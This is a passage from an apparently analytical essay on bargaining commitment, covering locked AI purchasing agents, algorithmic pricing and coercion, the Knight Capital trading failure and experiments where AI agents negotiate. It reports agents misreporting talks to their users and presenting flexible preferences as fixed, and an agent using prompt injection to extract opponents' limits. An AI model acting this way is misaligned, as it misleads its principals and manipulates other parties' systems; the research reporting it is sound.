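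The lock also works only if the buyer can respond to it. A purchasing agent whose range ends at 92 cannot pay 93.50, however well the supplier proves its floor. Unless the agent escalates to a person, the talks fail. Before small suppliers could benefit from the lock, large customers would have to write rules for verified supplier floors into their software. They have no obvious reason to do so, except where the supplier is hard to replace or the law requires good-faith bargaining.

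Capable agents might help small suppliers at lower cost than locked ones. In Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' AI agents traded personal belongings, stronger agents got better prices without being locked. Liang and Xu's results make this less certain when the two sides use models from different providers, because Alibaba's strongest model was a poor seller against its American rivals. But a supplier can switch models at little cost, whereas it might lose its main customer by committing to an irrevocable price floor.

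### Binding bids

Procurement already uses irrevocable offers, and they usually help the parties reach deals. In a sealed tender, each supplier submits a price by a deadline without seeing the other bids. Tender rules commonly require bids to stay open for a fixed period, and a supplier that withdraws early may forfeit a deposit (a bid bond). The bond works like the bet in Schelling's house example, except that the supplier loses money for refusing to trade.

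Binding bids seldom cause an impasse because each supplier commits to a selling price while the buyer remains free to choose among the offers. When two parties have each promised to refuse the other's terms, neither is free to accept. The binding period also protects the buyer, because otherwise the winner could raise its price after the other bidders had moved on to other work.

The spare-part example from the previous section shows how competition changes the value of a firm limit. The buyer values the part at 100, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Suppliers submit sealed, binding bids, and the lowest wins. If there are n bidders and all of them bid as well as they can, a supplier with cost c bids

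c + (100 − c)/n.

A supplier with a cost of 40 therefore bids 70 against one rival and 52 against four. The buyer can also commit to a price ceiling. In this example, the best ceiling is 50, however many suppliers bid.

| Bidders | Buyer's average gain without a ceiling | With a ceiling of 50 | Tenders that fail because of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 42 | 25% |
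| 3 | 50 | 53 | 13% |
| 4 | 60 | 61 | 6% |

A single bidder would charge 100 without a ceiling, so the ceiling is the buyer's only protection. With four bidders, the ceiling adds only about 1. In every case shown, the buyer gains more from finding another bidder than from imposing a ceiling, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a large buyer in a competitive market would pay for an irrevocable agent.

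The example assumes that the bidders really compete and know their own costs. A binding bid can ruin a supplier that has misjudged the work. An AI agent could increase this risk. The weak models that accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment might also submit loss-making bids, which their owners could not withdraw without a penalty. A supplier that lets an agent bid should check each price before it becomes binding.

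### Public buyers

Governments often face stricter procurement rules than companies. In many countries, public bodies must award large contracts by tender, publish their criteria in advance and limit negotiation after the bids arrive. These rules exist mainly to prevent favouritism and corruption, but they also make an official's refusal believable, because the official has no legal power to improve the offer.

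A budget can have the same effect, as in Schelling's example of Congress. If a legislature has set aside 50 million for a bridge, the official cannot pay 60 million. But a sole bidder that knows the budget has a strong incentive to ask for 50 million, even if it could build the bridge for 30 million.

Most public commitments are weaker than they look, because authorities can usually cancel a tender before signing a contract, and a legislature can approve more money. The sole supplier of a warship or an essential medicine may expect both. A government might therefore value an irrevocable purchasing agent most when it has only one supplier.

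Failed negotiations also do the most harm when there is only one bidder. In the spare-part example, the ceiling then prevents half of all purchases. A shop can go without a product, but patients may have no substitute for a medicine. An impasse would harm them even if the agency's agent had been set up only to save money. Allowing an official to authorise a higher price in an emergency would weaken the government's bargaining position, but it would also limit that harm.

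## Trading and automated pricing

Online shops rarely bargain. They post prices, and their rivals set their own in response. A shop can still commit itself by using a pricing algorithm, a program that sets prices by a fixed rule. If the program responds to every rival's price cut within minutes, rivals learn that cutting prices wins few customers and have less reason to do it.

Pricing software can commit the shop to a rule even though the owner can rewrite it at any time, because owners revise their rules far less often than the software applies them. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) therefore treats an algorithm as a temporary commitment, which lasts until the seller updates it. A rival that changes its prices on Sunday can be fairly confident that the shop will respond on Monday by the same rule as last week. The rival doesn't need to inspect the code, because it can observe how the shop's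 prices respond each day.

### Five retailers and their allergy drugs

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) looked for this kind of commitment in online retail. According to the paper's 2021 draft, they collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They anonymized the retailers as A to E.

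| Retailer | When it changed prices | Average price of the same products, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Early each morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. When D changed the price of a product, A made 13% more price changes to that product than usual over the next three days, and B made 34% more. Brown and MacKay take this as a sign that software at A and B was tracking rivals' prices and following rules set in advance. They did not see the rules, so they inferred this commitment from the timing of the price changes. They also concluded that shipping costs were not the main cause of the price gaps.

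### How a fast rival softens competition

A small example from the draft shows why a fast rival can lead a slow shop to charge more. Two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose one shop fixes its price for a week while the other can respond at once. If the slow shop charges p, the fast shop earns most by charging (1 + p)/2. The slow shop can predict that if it raises its price to 1.50, the fast shop will go up to 1.25, so the slow shop will lose fewer customers than if its rival stayed at 1.

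| Fast shop's response | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same speed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Immediate | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

When the buyer of the machine locks her limit, the seller loses money. Here both shops gain at their customers' expense. The shop with the rigid price gains less than the one that adapts, but it may still choose to be rigid. If both shops could respond halfway through the week, each would go back to earning 1, and either would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slow one. If both were slow, either would pay up to 21% to become the fast one.

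Language models can take on similar roles. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes markets in which one model set a high price and lost sales, while the models that followed it profited. The models' dispositions determined which of them led, rather than size or better information. A firm whose agent holds most firmly to a high price may therefore benefit its rivals.

Prices can rise further if both shops use rules that respond to each other. Suppose each charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices then settle at 1.50, the level a cartel would choose, and each shop earns 1.50. If the rival's price were fixed at 1.50, a shop could cut its own to 1.25 and earn 1.56. But because the rival follows its rule, the same cut lowers the rival's price to about 1.42, and the shop earns only 1.46. Other rules of this simple form can support almost any price, however, so the model alone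 is not enough to predict that shops will reach the cartel price. Brown and MacKay expect prices above the competitive level, partly because simulated shops that adjusted their rules by trial and error usually reached such prices.

### What customers pay

To estimate the effect on customers, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' average prices and market shares. They calculated what the five would charge if all set prices simultaneously. Compared with that scenario, automated pricing raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%. It reduced consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they pay, by 4.1%. Retailer A, the fastest, gained 22% in profit, while D and E gained about 4%. If the same effect held for all personal-care products these retailers sell online, customers would lose about $300 million a year.

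The comparison is simulated because nobody has observed these retailers setting prices at the same time. Brown and MacKay used Google searches to estimate market shares and assumed that all five retailers had the same costs and that slower ones anticipated how faster ones would respond. In the model, differences between the retailers' customers can explain part of the price gaps, but the size of that part depends on those assumptions.

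### Forcing a rival's price up

So far, the fast shop has only given its best response to its rival's price. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider a firm that also commits to a pricing rule for many weeks and uses it to steer a rival that cares only about this week's profit.

In the two-shop example, suppose the fast shop's software charges 1.40 as long as the rival charges 1.60, and immediately switches to the most profitable response if the rival charges anything else. The rival earns 1.28 by charging 1.60 and at most 1.13 otherwise, so it complies. The fast shop earns 1.68, more than the 1.50 it would get from a cartel that shared the profit equally.

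The fast shop needs the commitment to keep itself from cutting its price. Once the rival is charging 1.60, the fast shop could earn slightly more that week by dropping to 1.30. The rival would then earn slightly less than it could by ignoring the scheme, so it would stop complying. Brown and MacKay find that this arrangement can leave customers worse off than a cartel would.

The rule can work even if the rival does not know about it. Brown and MacKay also model a naive firm that tries different prices and moves towards those that earn it more. Each time it tries a lower price, the fast firm lowers its own, so the naive firm gains few sales and concludes that its customers hardly care about price. A locked negotiating agent lacks this advantage in a one-off sale, because the other side cannot learn by trial and error.

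Whether any company does this deliberately is unknown. According to WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026), MacKay said the research did not examine which companies use the practice. But the tools for it are easy to buy. Brown and MacKay cite one pricing tool advertised as reacting to competitors within 90 seconds, and others that sellers can "set and forget". They also cite a 2025 study of petrol stations by Byrne and colleagues, which found that differences in pricing speed raise prices. After a legal settlement, one of the stations could no longer quickly track and respond to rivals' prices.

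### Where collusion begins

In a cartel, each firm gives up profit today because it expects the others to retaliate later if it doesn't. The rival in the coercion model has made no agreement and charges 1.60 because that is its most profitable price this week.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes high prices that arise without communication, which are generally lawful, from the price-fixing in the *Topkins* case, in which sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to carry out the agreement. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law cannot solve the problem when prices rise without collusion, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Brown and MacKay suggest barring algorithms from using rivals' prices directly, or limiting how often firms can change prices, as Austria and Australia have done for petrol.

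Banning pricing algorithms from responding to rivals' prices might not keep prices competitive. An algorithm that ignores competitors' prices cannot threaten them, so *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers whether regulators could permit all such algorithms. But their prices can still be predictable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) summarises work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one firm deploys a learning algorithm that does about as well over time as the best fixed price. If a second firm sets its prices to exploit how that algorithm learns, prices end up above the competitive level.

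High prices are also poor evidence of commitment. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which prices can reach collusive levels even though firms make no commitment and assume they cannot influence their rival's prices.

### Sellers who cannot change their rules

Researchers can impose commitment in laboratory experiments, whereas in field studies they have to infer it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked participants to design a pricing rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. Each rule then competed with another participant's for 50 periods, and neither participant could change their rule during that time. In each period, the cheaper seller made the only sale, at a whole-number price between 2 and 10.

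In theory, every price in that range could be stable. Most of the features Hillenbrand and colleagues added to the dashboard, such as a warning about price wars, raised prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a ready-made tit-for-tat rule, which matches a rival's price. When language models designed the rules instead, reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people did, mostly with tit-for-tat. Models without reasoning undercut each other more often, and their prices stayed low.

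Every participant had to stick to their chosen rule, so the experiment shows which rules sellers choose under commitment, but not how much difference that commitment makes. Delegating pricing to software may raise prices only briefly. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants who could delegate to an algorithm, or receive its advice, started with higher prices than those who set prices unaided. Their prices soon fell, and by the last game the difference in starting prices was no longer statistically significant.

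### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

An automated pricing rule can also go wrong when nobody is monitoring it. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon, one that set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's and another that set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, until a book about flies cost nearly $24 million. The sellers probably lost only a few sales. A trading firm whose software makes a comparable mistake could lose much more, because thousands of counterparties may be ready to trade with it.

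That happened to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

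On July 27, 2012, Knight began installing new software that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

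The eighth server then began to fill customers' orders but did not register when they were complete, so it kept sending more. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The loss almost bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013).

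Knight was free to stop trading and had an override, but it had no clear procedure for using the override, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. An agent that its owner could not stop would have kept trading until it ran out of money or an outsider cut it off. A trading firm would also gain little from an agent that holds firm, because the firm's counterparties can easily trade with someone else.

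### Rules that require a brake

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with erroneous prices or sizes, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

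The rule relies mainly on automatic checks before an order reaches the market, since a person may press a stop button too late. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, concluded that a firm needs controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

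Since January 2018, standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, have required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". The firms must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they use.

These rules leave little room for an irrevocable trading agent. The American rule also affects customers who trade through a broker's connection, because the broker has to be able to block their orders. Even a customer that gave up its own controls could not remove the broker's. But cancelling an order does not undo a completed trade, so the power to stop an agent protects its owner only from trades that have not yet been executed.

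### Why binding quotes are safer

Financial markets nevertheless depend on small commitments. A dealer may offer to buy up to 100 shares at 99.99 each and to sell up to 100 at 100.01. She may change or withdraw the quote until someone accepts it, but then she generally has to trade at that price, even if news has just made it a bad one.

Her risk depends on the number of shares and how long the quote stands. Suppose the share price typically moves by 1 cent in a second. If each second's movement is independent of the last, the typical movement grows with the square root of time, so over an hour (3,600 seconds) it is 60 cents.

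| Time before she can update the quote | Typical price movement | Exposure on 100 shares | Exposure on 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 cent | $1 | $100 |
| 1 minute | 8 cents | $8 | $775 |
| 1 hour | 60 cents | $60 | $6,000 |

A dealer can cover a risk of $1 with the gap between her buying and selling prices, but to cover the risk of an hour's delay, she would have to widen that gap so much that customers would go elsewhere.

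Small individual commitments are safe only if something also limits their total. Knight's accidental trades averaged about 100 shares each, so almost any one of them would have been harmless. Knight had made a similar error in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated automatic quotes from test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the damage one bad quote could do by changing the system to stop quoting after each completed trade, but it did not review whether its other systems needed similar limits.

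A firm could give a purchasing agent the same protection. Each offer might bind the firm for ten minutes and for no more than 20 parts, and software could block new offers once total spending reaches a fixed amount. Such an offer is a promise to trade, like a binding bid in a tender.

A short lock is much weaker as a way to refuse the other side better terms. Suppose the buyer of the machine locks her limit at 220, and the seller expects an even split at 250 once the lock expires, so waiting would gain him 30. If each day of delay costs him 5, he will wait out any lock shorter than six days. A useful lock has to last longer than the other side is willing to wait, but expire before the owner's information goes out of date. A retailer's weekly price can meet both conditions, because rivals lose sales every day and the cost of allergy tablets changes slowly. In a merger, the other side may be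 able to wait for months, while a week's news can change what the company is worth.

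## Markets where AI agents bargain with each other

A seller who faces an AI purchasing agent can use an AI agent too. Hard bargaining might then work less well, because software does not get tired, or better, because a model trained to be helpful may concede too readily. Several experiments since 2025 have put AI agents on both sides, but nearly all used tough agents, which can still concede, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents committed to a position.

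### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. For a week the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employees, who then met to exchange the goods.

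Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Some employees wanted a friendly agent, while others wanted a hard bargainer, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more for their items. But they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and most of the advantage disappeared once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale, and using a stronger model made more difference than giving such instructions.

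| Change | Estimated effect on the price | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Opus instead of Haiku | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Buyer has Opus instead of Haiku | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Seller's instructions are aggressive, allowing for the asking price | $0.95 higher | No |
| Buyer's instructions are aggressive | $0.56 higher | No |

The median item sold for $12, so a couple of dollars was a substantial difference. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

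The lack of a statistically significant effect from aggressive instructions is only limited evidence that they don't work. By a rough calculation from the reported p-values, an aggressive seller could have earned between $0.80 less and $2.70 more per item, and an aggressive buyer could have paid between $3.30 less and $4.50 more. Both ranges include gains as large as those from a better model. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may also own different things. Adjusting for asking price may remove some of the effect of toughness along with the effect of better goods, because naming a high price is part of bargaining hard.

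The market did not test irrevocable commitment. It came close in one respect, because the owners could not intervene, like Schelling's board that cannot meet. But the instructions were private, so an agent that received a firm message had no proof that the sender would hold to it. Aggressive agents also remained free to concede. To test commitment, Anthropic would have had to lock randomly chosen agents at fixed prices, prove this to their counterparts, and count lost sales as well as gains.

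### Warmth, dominance and failed talks

A much larger experiment did find an effect of toughness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) reports on an MIT competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and the job involved several issues, so the two sides could increase the surplus by giving way on what mattered less to them.

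Vaccaro and colleagues used a language model to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). They then examined how the scores related to the results.

| Result | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer |
| Value claimed in price negotiations | More | More |
| Own points in negotiations over several issues | More | No significant difference |
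| Own points in those negotiations when they ended in a deal | Fewer | More |
| Joint value created | More | No significant difference |

The first three rows and the last include failed talks. Warm agents did well because they reached more deals, though their terms in multi-issue deals were worse. Dominant agents got better terms but lost part of the benefit because some of their talks ended in impasse. They also had longer conversations, which were more likely to end without a deal.

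In price negotiations, dominant agents did better on average, even counting impasses. A principal who cares only about the price of a single machine therefore has some reason to choose a dominant agent. That reason is weaker when a deal covers several issues, because the agent also has to find out what the other side wants.

These results are correlations, since participants chose their own instructions, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The competition also ranked agents partly on the impression they left on their opponents, which gave participants a reason to avoid extreme toughness. An agent can also be warm while holding a firm limit. If it is locked at 220, it can politely refuse 221, ask the seller what else he would like, and offer to collect the machine early. The competition did not test whether combining warmth with a firm limit would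 work.

According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, thinks warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. A committed agent could also gain most from these counterparts.

One of the agents best at claiming value used prompt injection, which means sending text that the other side's model treats as an instruction. It got opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, and when they proposed something worse than that, it asked how it was supposed to accept. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, but it extracted information that a human negotiator would probably have kept secret.

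This attack gives a buyer reason to fear exploitation, because the seller's agent could discover that she would pay 300. Locking her agent's limit at 220 would make that discovery useless, provided the seller believed the lock was real. A simpler defence is to tell her agent only that its limit is 220. The agent cannot reveal a figure it does not have, and she can still raise the limit later.

### Losing to a better agent

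*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) provides further evidence for the fear. It describes simulated sales of real consumer products between AI buyer and seller agents. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and Stanford HAI reports that weaker seller agents gave up as much as 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

Some losses were unrelated to the other side's skill. In one example, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, although the buyer had hoped to spend $500. A price check that the buyer could change at any time would have prevented this.

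Owners of weaker agents may not notice that they are getting worse deals. In Anthropic's market, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku agent's results. If losses are this hard to notice, demand for stubborn agents may depend more on what owners hear about exploitation than on how much they are exploited.

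An owner worried about having a weak agent can improve it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on negotiation exercises from business schools. In a job negotiation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, adding software that tracked what each side seemed to want and planned every round raised the joint value from 80% to 90% of the maximum. Business students averaged 87%. GPT-5, which reached 96% unaided, barely improved. The exercise measured how much value two copies could create together, so it does not show how well the added software would protect a weak agent from a strong one.

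### Claims of firmness and the owner's advice

Agents sometimes claim to be more constrained than they are. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven bargaining games. In some, both agents worked alone from written instructions. In others, one agent could also consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal.

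Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed constraint in 17% of negotiations when a user was involved and in 3% when they worked alone. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told its counterpart that the figure was non-negotiable. These claims correlated only very weakly with earnings (0.08). This fits the theory that an unverified commitment is worth little, although the experiment did not randomly assign the claims.

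The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, and its agent usually conceded in smaller steps. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user gave substantive advice only before the talks began, and it disappeared when the user sent only a neutral stock reply. An owner who briefs her agent and then cuts off contact might therefore keep about half the benefit of her involvement. But another language model simulated the users, so real owners might give worse advice.

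An owner who keeps an override may also concede for no reason if the agent misreports the talks. Pan and colleagues found that in about 13% of negotiations with a user, the agent gave that user wrong or incomplete information about the talks. In one case, it said that the seller refused to lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

### Choosing an agent as a game

The experiments so far treat the choice of agent as given, but an agent's earnings depend on which agent the other side has chosen. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, therefore analyse that choice as a game that the principals play before their agents meet. The choice between flexible and committed agents described earlier is a small game of this kind.

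In one example, two firms negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. This tool adds to the surplus but shifts bargaining power towards that firm.

| Agents chosen | First firm's gain | Second firm's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Weak models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
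| Weak models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |

The first firm always does better with the weak model, and the second always does best with the weak model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would do better if they both used strong models without the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator that changes this earlier game but not the negotiation. If the platform where the firms meet banned the tool, both would use weak models and their combined payoff would rise to 8.47. The second firm would lose 0.05, so it might oppose the ban.

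A mediator can charge for a choice instead of banning it. In the machine game, a platform could charge any principal who uses a committed agent a fee of 31. Committing against a flexible agent would then bring 49 instead of 80, less than the 50 from an even split. Staying flexible would be better whatever the other side did, so the platform would never collect the fee. Rewarding flexibility instead would cost the platform over 60 for every sale worth 100, because it would have to pay each side more than 30 whenever both were flexible.

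A platform must be able to detect committed agents to charge them a fee, but it can recommend who should commit without detecting anything. Suppose it tosses a coin, then tells one principal to commit and the other to stay flexible. The one told to stay flexible knows that the other side is committed, so she gets 20 by obeying and nothing by committing too. The one told to commit gets 80 by obeying and would get only 50 by staying flexible. Neither gains by disobeying, no talks fail, and each averages 50 over many sales. If they had chosen independently in the mixture described earlier, each would have averaged 32. Game theorists call this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It requires both principals to trust the coin, and whoever is told to yield may be unwilling to accept 20 in an important deal.

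Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried their proposal on data from earlier bargaining games between 13 language models. They calculated that if each side chose its model freely, both would pick versions of Claude. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined gain by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving the principals vouchers if both complied, would raise it by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about 10% of the original gain.

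The first result depends on leaving one older Gemini model off the list. If that model is included, the principals could settle on it and end up worse off than with no mediator. A platform that sells its own models would also have a commercial reason to recommend them. The calculation assumes principals know how every pair of models performs, and it has not been tested in a real market.

### Contracts that bind both agents

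Committing together can also help both sides. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this in a game on a board of red and blue squares. Two AI agents had to cross the board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they entered. One started with red chips and the other with blue, apart from a few green chips for the start and finish. Each scored 20 points for finishing, plus 5 for every chip it had left.

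On many boards, at least one agent needed the other's chips. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they didn't have to keep those promises. Across six models, they broke them 32% of the time on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. So an agent that pays first risks getting nothing in return.

In another version, the agents could first negotiate a contract specifying which squares each would provide chips for. Software transferred the promised chips, and an agent that had run out of them scored zero. Contracts raised the average combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both agents needed help, both finished in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract.

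The results depended heavily on the form of the contract. When it stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, both agents finished in only 46% of these games. They proposed and accepted fewer additional trades, often because they treated the contract as already covering what they needed.

On boards where only one agent needed help, the contract raised that agent's average score by 68%. The stronger agent's score did not change significantly. It could have demanded more for its help, but these contracts often gave both sides the same number of squares. Contracts in which agents promised each other points for finishing were less even. On 39% of the boards where one side was stronger, only one agent received any points from the other.

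The contract over squares raises the surplus by binding an agent to do what it has already agreed to do, while the buyer's lock at 220 binds her agent to refuse a trade that would benefit both sides. The same software could enforce either kind of commitment, so a platform that wants to allow only the first kind would have to restrict what agents can bind themselves to. Wyse and colleagues did not let agents lock in a demand before negotiating the contract, so their experiment does not show whether the gains would persist if they could. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, and the agents had no later games in which to retaliate.

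### How easily the other side can leave

In the machine game, a flexible agent accepted 20 because its only alternative was nothing. In a market with many traders, it can look for another partner. Let k be the cost of each new meeting and q the share of agents committed to demanding 80. The agent needs 1/(1 − q) further meetings on average to find a flexible partner and gain 50. It therefore does better to leave than to accept 20 if

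k < 30(1 − q).

| Cost of each new meeting | Share of committed agents below which it pays to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 25 | 17% |

An agent that demands 80 out of 100 never makes a deal if every flexible agent leaves to find another partner. Software should make leaving more common, because an agent can ask a hundred sellers for a price at almost no cost. When nearly all agents are flexible, a committed agent can get at most about 50 + k, where k is what it costs the other agent to find a new partner. If k is 5, the committed agent can get 55 but not 80.

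Moderately expensive search can have the opposite effect. Suppose a new meeting costs 15 and 60% of agents are committed. Flexible agents now accept 20, because searching again costs too much. But a committed agent that meets another committed one can pay 15 and try again, where previously it got nothing. Committed agents average 57.5 and flexible agents 32, so more principals commit, until the share reaches about 78%. If fewer than half the agents had been committed at the start, flexible agents would have left to search again, and the demand for 80 would have failed. Two markets with identical costs can therefore end up with very different agents, depending on the share committed at the start.

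As in Walmart's auctions, the side with more alternatives can get better terms without a lock. In Anthropic's market, an Opus agent offered a laboratory-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. A seller gains most from a lock when buyers cannot find a second supplier.

### Lasting identities and reputation

Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so the agents may have no stable reputation. If a firm's agents appear under a new name for each deal, the firm loses sales when they refuse offers, but those refusals don't lead other parties to demand less in later deals.

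When agents have permanent identities, reputation makes stubbornness more rewarding for firms whose customers have few alternatives and less rewarding for firms with many competitors. If a platform publishes how often each firm's agents walk away, a long record of failed talks makes the next refusal more believable when it comes from the only maker of a component, and its customers have nowhere else to go. The same record would hurt one of a hundred sellers of printer paper, because buyers would avoid its agents before talks began.

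Past behaviour can also damage a useful reputation. The prompt-injection agent in the MIT competition left a poor impression, but this did not affect later deals because Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations. In a market with permanent identities, other agents could refuse to deal with it or ignore everything in its messages except the numbers.

An agent's reputation for honesty may depend as much on its model as on its owner. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had much lower rates. A seller who knows which model the buyer uses may discount the agent's claim that 220 is its final offer, even if the buyer has never lied to anyone. The buyer would then need proof from outside the model that the offer is final.

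### Many copies of one model

If a few models run most agents, their bargaining style spreads through the market. The models that Liang and Xu tested agreed with their own copies in nearly every negotiation. In a market full of such agents, the first one to commit to a demand will rarely meet another that has done the same, so it can usually take 80, or as much as the other side will give up rather than leave.

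A developer with a large market share has less to gain from making its model stubborn. Suppose that a model runs a share m of all agents, that every other agent is flexible, and that no agent can switch partners. If the developer trains the model to demand 80 out of 100 from everyone, two copies always reach an impasse, so its customers average 80(1 − m). This is better than an even split only if m is below 37.5%. A small developer could therefore advertise toughness, but a dominant developer's agents would mostly face each other and fail to reach a deal.

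The developer's restraint doesn't bind those customers, though. Each firm is a tiny part of the market, so it still gains by telling its own copy to hold out. If the developer allows this and enough firms do it, the impasses return.

If copies of a model could recognise each other, as the programs that trade only with identical code do, they could split the surplus evenly among themselves and demand 80 from everyone else. With a market share of m, the model's customers would then average 50m + 80(1 − m), which is more than 50 at any share below 100%. Firms with other models would have a strong reason to switch, and the advantage would shrink as they did, because fewer outsiders would be left to exploit. Once most had switched, a firm that could not would face a demand for 80 from almost every agent it met, and searching for another partner would no longer help.

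## Diplomacy and military crises

Two governments that dispute a border have to deal with each other, whereas a firm that dislikes an offer can usually look for another trading partner. Governments can also seldom rely on a judge. A firm can sue a customer who breaks a contract, but a government whose rival breaks a treaty usually has to retaliate or accept the loss.

States have more reason than firms to fear exploitation. A rival that wins one concession can come back for another, and gaining a port or a hill may make it stronger in the next dispute.

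The lack of a court also makes it harder for a state to bind itself. The buyer of the machine could put down a deposit of 100 that she would lose if she paid too much, but a government can repeal its laws, take back its deposit and order its engineers to unplug a computer. So states may have more to gain than firms from an irrevocable commitment, but they have fewer ways to make a credible one.

### Public threats and ratification

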